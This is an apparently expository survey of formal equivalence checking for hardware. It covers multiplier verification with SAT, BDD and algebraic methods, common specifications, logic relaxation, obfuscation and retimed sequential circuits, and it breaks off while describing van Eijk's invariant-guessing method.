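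The intermediate totals are still related. The Wallace tree's 49 and 28 add up to 77, which is the array's total after three rows, and the same relation holds for every pair of inputs. After its first digit, the Booth multiplier's total either equals the array's total after two rows or is lower by four times the first operand, depending on one bit of the second operand. In this example, the Booth total is −11 and the array's is 33. But these relations are equations between numbers that are each spread over many wires. SAT sweeping misses them because it looks for one wire that equals another or its inverse.

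### Where general-purpose methods stop

BDDs are poorly suited to comparing multipliers because they grow too large, even though they depend only on a circuit's function and not its structure. At each input, a BDD needs a separate node for every set of earlier values that could still lead to a different answer. Bryant proved in 1991 that for multiplication the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of bits. Beame and Liew explain that this is true even of a diagram for the middle bit of the product alone. Because this growth depends on the function, using BDDs to compare a multiplier with an exact copy of itself takes as much computation as comparing it with a Booth design.

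Bollig and Woelfel later proved a lower bound that grows as 2^(n/4) for diagrams that may read the inputs in a different order along each path. At 64 bits, that is only about 65,000, so the bound alone doesn't show that a 64-bit multiplier is too hard. In practice, Reda and Salem's 16-bit multiplier, described in the first section, was already too hard for BDDs alone, even though it was being compared with an optimised copy of itself.

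SAT solvers did little better. In 2016 Armin Biere submitted multiplier problems to the annual SAT solver competition. Some required proving that xy = yx, which is equivalent to checking an array multiplier against the swapped copy in the table. Biere wrote that no known technique, given the problems as clauses, could handle this above 16 bits. The limit was the same for associativity, (xy)z = x(yz), and 12 bits for distributivity, x(y + z) = xy + xz. Two 16-bit numbers have about 4.3 billion combinations, so solvers were barely ahead of trying every case.

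These identities can replace a trusted reference circuit. If a designer checks one multiplier against another, someone has to check the second one too. But Beame and Liew show that any circuit that satisfies distributivity and x × 1 = x must be a correct multiplier, provided that the adder used in the test is correct. For example, the two identities together give x × 3 = x × (1 + 1 + 1) = x + x + x.

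### Short proofs that solvers do not find

Biere conjectured that any resolution proof of an identity such as xy = yx must grow exponentially with the number of bits. If he was right, no improvement to clause-learning solvers could avoid this growth, because they depend on resolution.

Beame and Liew disproved the conjecture for every identity of degree two, which includes commutativity and distributivity. They constructed polynomial-size resolution proofs for array and Booth multipliers, and for diagonal multipliers, a variant of the array that passes each carry to the next row. For Wallace trees, their proofs have size n^O(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

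The main idea is to look at only a narrow strip of columns. Suppose two 64-bit array multipliers, one computing xy and the other yx, disagree, and the lowest output bit on which they differ is in column k. Carries only move left, so the columns to the left of k can't affect that bit, and the proof can discard them.

The proof also discards every column more than six places to the right of k, where six is the base-2 logarithm of 64. The carries from those columns can now take any value. Each multiplier has fewer than 64 of them, and each is worth 2^(k−6), so together they are worth less than 64 × 2^(k−6) = 2^k. The partial products in the remaining columns are the same in both circuits. The two totals must therefore differ by less than 2^k, but disagreeing first at column k requires a difference of exactly 2^k. The proof reaches this contradiction using only seven of the 128 columns, which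 Beame and Liew call a critical strip.

A person can follow that argument in a few lines by adding up the carries. Resolution works only with clauses, so the proof has to go through the strip row by row. At each row, it needs to keep at most 4 log n bits and can discard the rows above. For 64-bit operands, that is at most 24 bits, or about 17 million combinations. The proof repeats this for each of the 2n possible positions of the first disagreement. If one of the multipliers has a bug, at least one strip will have a satisfying assignment.

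The whole proof of commutativity takes on the order of n⁶ log n steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 67 million steps at 16 bits and 400 billion at 64. By comparison, a truth table for two 64-bit operands would have 2¹²⁸ rows, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Some identities need longer proofs. The proof that x(x + 1) = x² + x takes about n¹⁰ log n steps, because each bit of x enters the multiplier twice and the proof has to scan the strip from both ends.

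The result for Wallace trees is less useful at practical sizes. Carries pass through many layers, so the proof has to store on the order of log² n bits. The main term in the bound is 2^(8 log² n), which is 2²⁸⁸ at 64 bits, far more than the number of rows in the truth table. The bound is smaller than the truth table only for operands of more than 256 bits. Beame and Liew did not try to optimise these figures, so there may be much shorter proofs.

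A short proof can therefore exist even when a solver can't find it. Beame and Liew note that solving times on these problems grow almost exponentially, which suggests that solvers don't find proofs even as good as theirs. Kissat had the same difficulty with two identical circuits in the previous section. The critical-strip proof splits on the first wrong output bit, ignores most of the circuit and then reads the bits in a particular order. Those choices come from knowing that the circuit is a multiplier, and they aren't apparent from a list of clauses. Beame and Liew suggest adding such guidance to solvers or to the formulas they receive.

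Their proofs also rely on one kind of similarity, because the contradiction in the strip depends on the two circuits having the same partial products, even though they add them up differently. The method extends to comparing two different multipliers if both start from the usual table of partial products. For circuits that don't, Beame and Liew expect the difficulty to depend somewhat on how similar they are. The method did not extend to associativity, because (xy)z multiplies twice and the inner multiplier doesn't reduce to a narrow strip.

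### Checking each circuit against multiplication itself

Algebraic verification doesn't need a second circuit. It turns each gate into an equation between ordinary numbers, in which every signal is 0 or 1. An AND gate with inputs x and y outputs xy, an inverter outputs 1 − x, and an XOR gate outputs x + y − 2xy. Since every signal is 0 or 1, x² can always be replaced by x. The specification of a 2-bit multiplier is also a polynomial:

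8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀)

The a's and b's are the bits of the two operands and the s's are the bits of the output. The circuit is correct if this polynomial equals 0 on every input. Suppose that the circuit adds a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ to get the sum bit s₁ and a carry c, then adds c and a₁b₁ to get s₂ and s₃. Its equations include:

- s₀ = a₀b₀
- s₁ = a₁b₀ + a₀b₁ − 2c
- s₂ = a₁b₁ + c − 2s₃

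The verifier starts at the outputs and substitutes these equations into the specification. Replacing s₂ turns 8s₃ + 4s₂ into 4a₁b₁ + 4c, because the two 8s₃ terms cancel. Replacing s₁ adds 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ − 4c, which cancels the carry term 4c. Replacing s₀ leaves 4a₁b₁ + 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁ + a₀b₀, the product of the operands. Subtracting that product gives 0, so the circuit is correct.

This procedure gives a definite answer because the gate equations, taken in order from outputs to inputs, form a Gröbner basis. Dividing by a Gröbner basis always leaves the same remainder, whatever the order of the steps. The circuit is correct exactly when the remainder is 0. A nonzero remainder contains only input bits, and the verifier can use it to find an input on which the circuit is wrong.

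The polynomials can become enormous before their terms cancel. In the example, the equations already describe whole adders, so terms cancel immediately. If the verifier substitutes one AND gate at a time, they cancel later. In *Extracting Linear Relations from Gröbner Bases for Formal Verification of And-Inverter Graphs*, Kaufmann and Berthomieu (2024) show that the specification of a 2-bit multiplier grows from 8 terms to 13 after four substitutions. They cite a study in which the intermediate polynomials for 16-bit multipliers exceeded a million terms.

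Carry-lookahead adders are especially difficult. They save time by computing each carry directly from the inputs. The formula for the fourth carry already has five products, and the longest multiplies five signals. The program AMulet2 avoids the problem by replacing the final adder with a ripple-carry adder and using a SAT solver to prove the two adders are equivalent. The rest of the circuit stays the same, so this step is an equivalence check between two very similar designs.

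These methods can verify much larger multipliers than the ones that start from clauses. Beame and Liew report that in 2016 an algebraic method verified 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes and 128-bit multipliers in under two hours. Kaufmann and Berthomieu later tested several programs on 15 array multipliers that ABC had optimised in five ways. The table gives the times for their own program, MultiLinG, and for the fastest program that solved all 15.

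| Operand size | Nodes in the circuit | DynPhaseOrderOpt | MultiLinG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 7,800 | 0.2–0.3 s | 0.8–1.7 s |
| 64 bits | about 32,000 | 1.0 s | 11–12 s |
| 128 bits | about 130,000 | 6–8 s | 229–233 s |

Optimisation was a serious problem for some of the other programs. AMulet2 solved all 192 multipliers in a second, unoptimised set but only 4 of the 15 optimised ones, because it has to find the boundary between the final adder and the rest of the circuit, and synthesis blurs that boundary. DynPhaseOrderOpt solved all 15 optimised multipliers but only 163 of the 192 unoptimised ones. MultiLinG solved just 29 of the 192, including 13 that DynPhaseOrderOpt could not, all of them with carry-lookahead adders.

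*Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) presents TalisMan2.0, the first program to solve both sets. It solved each of the 207 multipliers within a five-minute limit. A 64-bit Wallace multiplier with a ripple-carry final adder took about five seconds, with or without Booth rows. A similar tree with a carry-lookahead adder took 88 seconds.

TalisMan2.0 finds candidate relations between signals and then tries to prove them, much as SAT sweeping does. It takes a small part of the circuit, samples the values its signals can have, and uses linear algebra to find equations that fit all the samples. A SAT solver then proves each equation or finds a counterexample, which becomes a new sample. SAT sweeping looks for pairs of equal signals in two designs, whereas TalisMan2.0 looks for linear equations within one design, such as x + y + z = s + 2c. These equations can capture relations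 among several signals that don't appear between any two of them.

As in sweeping, plain random inputs miss rare behaviour. When Hofstadler and colleagues replaced their usual sampler with plain random inputs, the program failed on 24 multipliers. The program also needs both of its methods for rewriting the specification. It solved 98 of the 207 multipliers with only linear equations and 79 with only ordinary substitution.

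Another obstacle is that the specification of a 64-bit multiplier has coefficients as large as 2¹²⁷, which are too big for a processor to handle in one step. TalisMan2.0 does the whole calculation eight times, each time keeping only remainders after division by a different 16-bit prime. The value of the specification is always smaller than the product of the eight primes, so if it is divisible by each of them, it must be 0.

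In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (November 2026), Kaufmann and Saccomani produced computer-checked proofs for all 192 unoptimised multipliers. Earlier programs could output one certificate for the algebra and another for the SAT solver, but nothing proved that both certificates described the circuit in the input file. Kaufmann and Saccomani combined the two into one theorem in the proof assistant Lean, which reads the file itself. They did this with both AMulet2 and the latest version of TalisMan, and Lean checked each theorem in under seven minutes. With TalisMan, each theorem relied on between 62 and 16,997 guessed equations.

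The 192 circuits cover every combination of two ways of forming the rows, eight ways of adding them up and twelve final adders. Since each circuit is proved equal to the same product, the 192 proofs show that all 18,336 possible pairs are equivalent, including Wallace against Booth, without anyone looking for a matching signal between two designs. This is the best evidence so far that a proof of equivalence can be tractable for two designs that differ inside, if there is a good specification to compare each one with.

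The internal structure of each circuit still matters. These methods work well because multipliers consist largely of adders, and an adder can be described by a simple linear equation. Optimisation can break up the adders without changing what the circuit computes. *BoolE* (2025) describes a program that finds them again by working out many equivalent ways to write the same logic. Running this program first made an existing algebraic verifier 2,825 times faster on an optimised 24-bit multiplier, and let it verify larger ones. Verification is therefore much easier when the verifier can recognise the steps of binary addition in a circuit, whether or not the circuit resembles another multiplier.

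The method also needs a specification that is easy to write as a polynomial, which most of the logic on a chip lacks, although multiplication has one. Beame and Liew add that algebraic methods require someone to separate the multiplier from the surrounding circuit, because these methods handle ordinary logic far less well than SAT solvers do. The 15 optimised multipliers are a fairly narrow test, because all of them began as the same simple array design.

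### Matching signals that are hard to prove equal

The opposite problem arises when two designs have many matching signals but each match is hard to prove. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* studies this in 50 pairs of industrial circuits made of adders and multipliers. In one pair with 12,499 gates, random simulation left 113 candidate matches, and removing repeated structures reduced these to 48. The researchers tried to prove each one with a SAT solver and with a method called exact simulation, allowing an hour per attempt. The table shows eight of the 48 matches.

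| Gates | Inputs | SAT solver | Exact simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 18 | 1.75 s | under 0.01 s |
| 678 | 24 | 137 s | 0.08 s |
| 807 | 26 | 904 s | 0.65 s |
| 950 | 28 | over an hour | 2.9 s |
| 2,262 | 32 | over an hour | 132 s |
| 360 | 36 | under 0.01 s | over an hour |
| 1,310 | 64 | under 0.01 s | over an hour |
| 4,280 | 96 | under 0.01 s | over an hour |

The SAT solver ran out of time on ten of the matches, and exact simulation proved each of them in 3 to 132 seconds. Exact simulation ran out of time on 16 others, which the SAT solver proved almost instantly. The number of gates doesn't explain the difference. The SAT solver proved a match with 4,280 gates in under a hundredth of a second but could not prove one with 950 gates in an hour.

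Exact simulation computes the full truth table, packing many input combinations into each machine operation, so its running time depends mainly on the number of inputs. It takes up to four minutes for 32 inputs and about half a day for 40. The SAT solver, by contrast, is slow on long chains of XOR gates, which are common in arithmetic because the sum bit of every adder is an XOR. In the worst case, a resolution proof about such a chain needs exponentially many clauses. For the middle output bit of two 16-bit multipliers, SAT solvers found no proof in 12 hours, while exact simulation took four minutes.

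The researchers built a checker, HybridCEC, that estimates how dense the XOR chains are around each candidate match and uses the estimate to choose a method. With an hour for each pair of circuits, it solved 45 of the 50 pairs, while ABC's sweeping program solved 25. HybridCEC was more than 100 times faster than ABC on 30 percent of the pairs and more than 1,000 times faster on 12 percent. ABC was faster on only one pair, which it solved in 14 seconds while HybridCEC took 82. The researchers used one of these circuits to help set the threshold for choosing a method, so the gains may be smaller on other circuits.

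The most informative test switched off exact simulation and left the rest of the program unchanged. HybridCEC then solved only 27 pairs, because it could still look for the same matches but could not prove enough of them. With exact simulation alone, it solved 18. In the 12,499-gate example, 20 calls to exact simulation took about 24 minutes, while 28 calls to the SAT solver took 0.06 seconds. A few difficult matches can therefore take up nearly all the running time, even when the two designs have many matches.

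### Language models that propose the relations

Several programs from 2026 use language models to guess useful relations, while a conventional checker tests whether they are true. They work on circuits with memory, where the checker must show that the circuit never reaches a bad state. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), a model reads the hardware description and suggests relations that might help. The checker throws away the wrong ones, so a mistake by the model can waste time but can't produce a false proof. *CIll* (2026) has ChatGPT-5.2 write such relations into the hardware description as extra assertions. Too many assertions can slow the checker down, so the program allows six more seconds for each one.

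*Agentic-IC3* (2026) applies the idea to two copies of a multiplier that takes several clock cycles. The task is to prove that both copies always signal completion at the same time. Each copy finishes early if either operand is 0. The model proposed three relations: the first operands are equal, the second operands are equal unless the first operand is 0, and both copies are busy at the same time. The checker accepted all three and completed the proof. The second relation is weaker than equality but sufficient, because both copies finish early when the first operand is 0, whatever the second operand is.

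That proof covers when the multipliers finish, not whether their products are equal. To check the products, TalisMan2.0 gets its guesses from sampling and linear algebra. *ReVEAL* brings machine learning closer to that problem by using a graph neural network to help work out how an optimised multiplier was built.

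## Circuits that share a design plan nobody discloses

Two engineers can work from the same block diagram and still build circuits that have no internal signals in common. One might pass a number from block to block in binary, while the other gives each possible value its own wire. Both circuits go through the same steps in the same order, but SAT sweeping finds nothing to merge. A checker may still be able to prove them equivalent, depending largely on whether someone specifies the block boundaries.

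### One plan, two encodings

In *Combinational Verification based on High-Level Functional Specifications* (1998), Goldberg, Kukimoto and Brayton pointed out that a simple change to a circuit can leave it with no internal signal equal to any in the original. They preferred to call two circuits similar if both could be derived from the same high-level description through different sequences of local changes. A checker given only two lists of gates lacks that description.

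Eugene Goldberg later defined the shared description precisely and called it a common specification. It is a circuit of blocks whose signals can take more than two values. Each real circuit implements every block in gates and uses its own binary code for the values. For example, one block might count how many of three inputs are 1, and the next might output 1 if the count is 1 or 2.

| Count | First circuit (carry, sum) | Second circuit (one wire per count) | Output of both |
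|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 |

The first circuit computes its output as carry XOR sum, and the second ORs its two middle wires. Neither the carry nor the sum equals any of the four wires or the inverse of one. But switching from one input to another changes the carry or the sum exactly when it changes at least one of the four wires. Goldberg calls such blocks toggle equivalent. Two single-output blocks are toggle equivalent only if their outputs are equal or opposite, which is the relation that SAT sweeping checks for. Ordinary cut points are therefore the special case in which every block has one output.

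Blocks with more outputs allow far more variety. There are about 21 trillion ways to assign the sixteen 4-bit codes to sixteen values, and each gives a different but toggle-equivalent block.

### Checking with the plan

Goldberg (2005) proved in *On equivalence checking and logic synthesis of circuits with a common specification* that two circuits have a common specification exactly when they can be split into toggle-equivalent blocks with the same connections between them. The paper also gives an efficient way to check a proposed split. The patent *Systems, methods, and apparatus to perform logic synthesis preserving high-level specification* describes the steps of the method.

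The checker goes through the pairs of blocks from inputs to outputs. For each pair, it works out which output codes can occur together. The two counting blocks together have six output wires, which allow 64 combinations, but only the four in the table occur. The checker confirms that each code in one circuit goes with exactly one code in the other, and then considers only those four combinations at the next pair of blocks. The two outputs of that pair agree in all four, so the circuits are equivalent. If an intermediate pair fails the test, the proposed split is wrong, though the circuits may still be equivalent.

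Checking one pair of blocks can take time exponential in their size, but the number of pairs grows only linearly with the size of the circuit. If no block exceeds some fixed size, the whole check therefore takes linear time. The designer only has to disclose which gates belong to which block, because the checker can compute the codes.

A synthesis tool that builds the new circuit block by block already has this list and can pass it on. Tools that move registers can likewise record their steps. Merging neighbouring blocks gives the tool more room to optimise, but makes each pair slower to check.

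Knowing even one block of a circuit's design can make its BDD smaller. Goldberg and colleagues built nine circuits in which an adder feeds a standard benchmark circuit, and optimised each as a whole. An ordinary BDD describes the outputs in terms of the two numbers that enter the adder. Their method describes them mainly in terms of the sum, which requires a rule for finding two numbers that produce any given sum. This is easy for an adder (for 9, the rule could give 4 and 5), but for an unknown block it is a satisfiability problem. The new diagrams had between 5 and 54 times fewer nodes. The largest ordinary diagram had 4.1 million nodes and took 557 seconds, while its replacement had about 605,000 nodes and took about 60 seconds.

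### Checking without the plan

In 2004 Goldberg and Yakov Novikov turned the problem into a class of SAT formulas called M(p). Each formula can be satisfied only by an input on which two circuits with a common specification differ, and p limits the size of the blocks. The circuits are equivalent, so no such input exists. For any fixed p, resolution can prove this in a linear number of steps. Goldberg and Novikov also knew of a polynomial-time algorithm for the class, though the degree of the polynomial rises with p. Even so, SAT solvers based on resolution did badly on the formulas.

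The linear proof length and the polynomial running time are theorems. The exponent grows in the known algorithm, but nobody has shown that it must grow in every algorithm. The solvers' failure is an experimental result from 2004. Goldberg's 2005 claim that checking is hard when the common specification is unknown also rests on experiments.

The patent estimates how large the search for an unknown plan would be. If blocks have up to ten gates, the number of pairs of candidate blocks is proportional to the tenth power of one circuit's size times the tenth power of the other's. For two circuits of 1,000 gates, that is about 10⁶⁰ pairs, compared with roughly 100 if the plan is known. If the checker finds a toggle-equivalent pair, it still can't determine whether the pair belongs to the plan or matches by chance. The estimate is not a lower bound on the work, because it counts arbitrary groups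 of gates. Requiring every block to be a connected piece of the circuit would leave far fewer candidates.

*On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* (Goldberg, 2026) explains why a clause-learning solver can miss a short proof that follows the blocks. Goldberg views such a solver as essentially searching the truth table, although each learned clause rules out a large part of it at once. The solver doesn't have to finish relating the signals at one stage of the circuits before it moves to the next.

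There is also a general obstacle to finding proofs efficiently. A proof system is automatizable if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. In 2001 Alekhnovich and Razborov showed that resolution is not automatizable unless a class of problems that researchers believe to be hard is tractable. This result concerns resolution as a whole and does not show that M(p) is hard, since M(p) has a polynomial-time algorithm for every fixed p.

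### Similarity without equal signals

A common specification is used to compare whole blocks, while *Equivalence Checking By Logic Relaxation* (Goldberg, 2015) compares individual signals. For each signal v in one circuit, let S(v) be a set of signals in the other circuit whose values always determine v. The circuits are structurally similar if every v has a small S(v), and the smaller the sets, the more similar the circuits. In two identical circuits, every set has one member. In the counting example, the wires for "exactly two" and "exactly three" together determine the carry, so its set has two members.

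Goldberg calls a comprehensive definition of similarity "a tall order" and offers this one as an example. It covers many pairs of circuits that have no cut points. Suppose two circuits each have a switch h that forces the output to 0 when h is off. One designer applies the switch to every input and the other only to the output.

| Switch at the inputs | Switch at the output | Relation |
|---|---|---|
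| p′ = (a AND h) AND (b AND h) | p = a AND b | p′ = p AND h |
| q′ = (c AND h) AND (d AND h) | q = c AND d | q′ = q AND h |
| f = p′ XOR q′ | r = p XOR q | f = r AND h |
| | g = r AND h | f = g |

Every gate in the left-hand circuit depends on h, but only the last gate in the right-hand circuit does. No internal signal on one side can therefore equal an internal signal on the other, so sweeping has no matching signals to use before the outputs. But S(p′) is {p, h} and S(q′) is {q, h}, so two signals are enough to determine each. The similarity runs in one direction only, because when h is 0, every gate on the left outputs 0 and gives no information about p or q.

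A proof can use these relations just as it would equalities. The statement p′ = p AND h takes three short clauses, like any AND gate. These clauses and the corresponding ones for q′ are enough to show that f equals g. A larger circuit would need a few more short clauses for each signal.

### Recording only what equal inputs rule out

Goldberg's method, logic relaxation, finds such relations without guessing their form. It gives each circuit its own inputs and adds a separate condition that the inputs are equal. Without that condition, more combinations of values can appear on the wires at a cut through both circuits. A boundary formula must exclude every combination that appears only when the inputs differ, and allow every combination that appears when they are equal. It may exclude or allow combinations that no inputs can produce.

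That last freedom keeps the formula small. In the earlier example of a false negative, the cut points could never take the values y = 1 and z = 0. A complete description of the cut must exclude that case and every other impossible combination within each circuit, and more complicated circuits have more of them. A boundary formula can ignore these combinations because they are impossible whether or not the two circuits receive equal inputs.

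Goldberg proved that if every set S(v) at a cut has at most k members, there is a boundary formula with at most 2ᵏ clauses per signal, each with at most k + 1 literals. This bound supports the claim that the formula's size depends on how similar the circuits are rather than how complex they are. If every signal at the cut has an equal partner, the formula can list the equalities, as an ordinary cut-point proof does.

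The checker builds a series of boundary formulas, moving from the inputs to the outputs. It finishes each formula when that formula makes the previous one redundant. At the end, only the two output wires remain. If neither circuit is constant, independent inputs can make either output 1 while the other is 0. If the last formula excludes both disagreements, equal inputs can never produce them, and the circuits are equivalent.

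Each step uses partial quantifier elimination, which derives only the consequences of the previous boundary formula and leaves out facts that hold within either circuit alone. *Partial Quantifier Elimination By Certificate Clauses* (2020) claims that similarity exponentially reduces the computation this operation needs. But the theorem about S(v) limits the length of the clauses, not the time a program needs to find them.

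### Tests on multipliers

Goldberg first compared boundary formulas with complete descriptions of a cut, using two identical copies of a circuit that computes the middle output bit of a multiplier. The cut came after the first level of gates. At 13 bits, the complete description had 19,261 clauses and took 1,299 seconds to compute, while the boundary formula had 674 and took 0.9 seconds. At 16 bits, the program could not finish the complete description in an hour. It found a boundary formula with 1,411 clauses in three seconds, although 300 two-literal clauses stating the equalities would have been enough.

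A harder test added a switch h to the same multiplier circuit, at the inputs in one copy and at the output in the other. Vigyan Singhal suggested the example.

| Operand size | Logic relaxation | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 4.5 s | 10 s |
| 12 bits | 11 s | 142 s |
| 14 bits | 25 s | 3,667 s |
| 15 bits | 40 s | 11,237 s |
| 16 bits | 70 s | over 6 hours |

Each extra bit multiplied ABC's time by about four on average, and logic relaxation's by about 1.6. This is good evidence that circuits can be similar enough for a quick proof even when they have no equal internal signals. It is weaker evidence that the pair is hard. Setting h to 1 turns the two circuits into copies of the same multiplier, and setting it to 0 makes both outputs 0. A checker that tried the two cases separately would have almost nothing left to prove, but it would need some basis for splitting on h rather than on one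 of the other 32 inputs.

The program also approximated the boundary formulas, because the available solver for partial quantifier elimination was too slow to compute them exactly. With approximate formulas, it can prove that circuits are equivalent but can't show that they differ. In a separate test on 100 faulty 16-bit multipliers, Goldberg used one exact formula close to the inputs. MiniSat found all 100 faults with the formula and 95 without it, and the median time fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.0. Proving the formula correct took a fraction of a second for a cut after three levels of gates, but much longer for a cut after four.

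Solvers for partial quantifier elimination remain the weak point. In *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT*, Goldberg reports that one solved a fairly low percentage of hardware benchmark problems, and writes that performance "can and should be drastically improved". Goldberg's 2026 paper extends the approach from circuits to any SAT formula. The solver gives some variables a twin, replaces each variable with its twin in some of the clauses, and then drops the requirement that the two be equal. Logic relaxation does this with the inputs that two circuits share. But there are exponentially many ways to divide the clauses between a variable and its twin, so the solver again needs information about where the useful boundaries are.

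### Hiding the plan on purpose

Cryptographers sometimes want circuits to be hard to compare. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its function. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) gives the formal requirement that no efficient program can determine which of two equivalent circuits of the same size was obfuscated. The security of the paper's construction depends on several unproven assumptions, including that certain systems of equations with random errors are hard to solve.

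Secure obfuscation prevents an efficient equivalence checker from benefiting from similarity between the original circuits. Suppose such a checker can prove that two separate obfuscations of an array multiplier are equivalent. It must succeed almost as often when one of the obfuscations is instead made from an equivalent Booth multiplier of the same size. Otherwise, someone could use its success rate to tell which multiplier had been obfuscated.

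The check can still be easy. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a known obfuscator that is simple but inefficient. It outputs the alphabetically first circuit of the given size that computes the same function. The obfuscator gives identical outputs for any two equivalent circuits of that size, so a checker only has to compare those outputs. If an obfuscator uses random bits, the owner can disclose the original circuit and those bits. Anyone can then rerun the obfuscator, confirm that it produces the obfuscated circuit, and rely on the guarantee that it preserves the function.

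A short proof of equivalence also makes it easier to prove an obfuscator secure. Earlier security arguments went through the inputs one at a time to replace one circuit with the other, which takes 2ⁿ steps for n input bits. Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin showed in 2022 that the argument can follow a propositional proof of equivalence instead, so the loss of security depends on the length of the proof rather than the number of possible inputs. For the claim that xy = yx with 64-bit operands, Beame and Liew's proof has far fewer steps than there are possible inputs.

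Jain and Jin also treated programs that accept inputs of any length. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, describes their result that the size of the obfuscated program need not grow with the input length if there is a proof of equivalence in Cook's theory PV, a formal system for reasoning about polynomial-time computation. Shi, Ma and Dai use such proofs in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence* to seek obfuscated circuits whose size grows only slightly faster than the original's.

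The obfuscator receives only one circuit, without the proof that it is equivalent to another. The existence of a short proof is enough for security, but an equivalence checker has to find one.

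## A circuit whose registers have been moved

Synthesis tools can make a chip faster by moving its registers to other places in the logic. The circuit still gives the same outputs, but its registers may now store different signals. A checker then can't pair up the registers of the two designs and compare the logic between them. It first has to work out how the contents of one set of registers relate to those of the other.

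### States and the product machine

A sequential circuit is a finite state machine whose state consists of the values its registers hold. To compare two such circuits, a checker feeds them the same inputs and treats them as one machine, the product machine, whose state consists of the values in both sets of registers. The circuits are equivalent if their outputs agree for every input in every state that the product machine can reach from its initial state.

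Most combined states may be unreachable. Two identical circuits with 50 registers each have 2¹⁰⁰ combined states, but the two copies always hold the same values, so at most 2⁵⁰ of those states can occur, which is fewer than one in a quadrillion.

The direct method starts at the initial state and collects the states reachable after one tick, two ticks and so on, until no new ones appear. BDDs can represent large sets of states compactly, but the number of rounds can still be very large. Van Eijk's *Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal* reports that this method took 65,536 rounds on a benchmark circuit that had only 16 registers before optimisation.

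### When the registers match

If a tool rewrites only the logic between registers, every register in one design has a partner in the other that always holds the same value. The checker confirms that partners start with equal values. It then assumes that all partners are equal on a given tick, and proves that the outputs match and that each pair will load equal values on the next tick. By induction, the circuits' outputs always match.

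Every step is a combinational check that covers only the logic between one layer of registers and the next, because the matched registers act as cut points. For two circuits with 1,000 registers and 100 outputs each, the checker makes 1,100 comparisons, although the product machine has 2²⁰⁰⁰ states.

*Equivalence Checking of Retimed Circuits* (Netolická, 2005) explains that Formality, the Synopsys equivalence checker, works this way. Commercial tools usually try to match registers by name first, because synthesis tends to keep a register's name or change it predictably. They can also compare registers by structure, such as which inputs and already matched registers feed each one, or by function, looking for registers that hold the same values in simulation. Formality also lets the user specify matches. A wrong match can make the check fail, but it can't produce a false proof, because the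 checker still has to show that the matched registers load equal values.

### Moving one register across a gate

Suppose circuit A computes a AND b, stores the result in a register r, and outputs r. Circuit B stores a in r₁ and b in r₂, and outputs r₁ AND r₂. All three registers start at 0.

Retiming means moving registers across gates without changing the circuit's behaviour. To turn A into B, a tool moves the register backward, from the output of the AND gate to its two inputs. The opposite move turns B into A and saves a register. Moving registers in either direction can also shorten the longest chain of gates between registers, which allows a faster clock.

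| Clock cycle | a | b | r | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ AND r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No register in A matches one in B, since r differs from r₁ in cycle 2 and from r₂ in cycle 4. But r equals the AND of r₁ and r₂ in every reachable state. Such a relation is called an invariant, and this one implies that the outputs agree.

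The base case holds because 0 = 0 AND 0. For the inductive step, the next value of r is a AND b. The next values of r₁ and r₂ are a and b, so their AND is also a AND b.

This step didn't use the assumption that the invariant held before the tick, because the registers in these circuits load new values at every tick. Most circuits sometimes keep old values. Suppose the three registers share an enable signal e, so that they load new values when e = 1 and keep their old values when e = 0. Netolická notes that a tool can move such registers across a gate only if they have the same control signals. When e = 1, the proof is the same as before. When e = 0, r keeps its value and so does r₁ AND r₂, so the two are equal after the tick only if they were equal before it.

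A checker that ignored the invariant would also consider states that can't occur. The three registers have eight combinations of values, and the outputs disagree in four of them, including r = 1, r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0. All four are unreachable, so reporting a mismatch in any of them would be a false negative.

If the tool moved registers but left every gate in place, the checker can verify the moves by arithmetic. It gives each gate a number, called its lag, that counts the registers moved backward across it. For a wire from gate u to gate v, the new number of registers is

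new count = old count + lag(v) − lag(u)

and it can't be negative. In the example, the AND gate has lag 1, and the inputs and output have lag 0. Each input wire goes from 0 registers to 1, and the output wire goes from 1 to 0. Around a closed loop the lags cancel, so retiming never changes the number of registers in a loop. The checker can solve these equations efficiently, but only if it can match the gates, which usually isn't possible once another tool has rewritten the logic.

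Moving a register backward also requires new initial values. If r starts at 0, three pairs of values for r₁ and r₂ work, but if r starts at 1, only one does. Sometimes no initial values work, for example when one gate feeds two registers that start with different values, because the gate can't output both values at once.

The checker can avoid this problem when it moves registers for its own purposes. In *Transformation-Based Verification Using Generalized Retiming*, Kuehlmann and Baumgartner check the first few cycles separately and use them to work out the initial states of the retimed circuit. They also allow "negative registers", which refer to future values and can't be built. In their example, moving registers reduces the number from six to four, and allowing negative registers reduces it to three. Fewer registers usually mean fewer states to explore.

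### Guessing the invariant

In 1998 van Eijk published a way to find invariants automatically, without exploring the reachable states. The method is the sequential counterpart of SAT sweeping, although van Eijk's program used BDDs. The checker first groups signals from both circuits that are equal in the initial state for every input. It then assumes that the signals in each group are equal in the current cycle and tests whether they must still be equal in the next.

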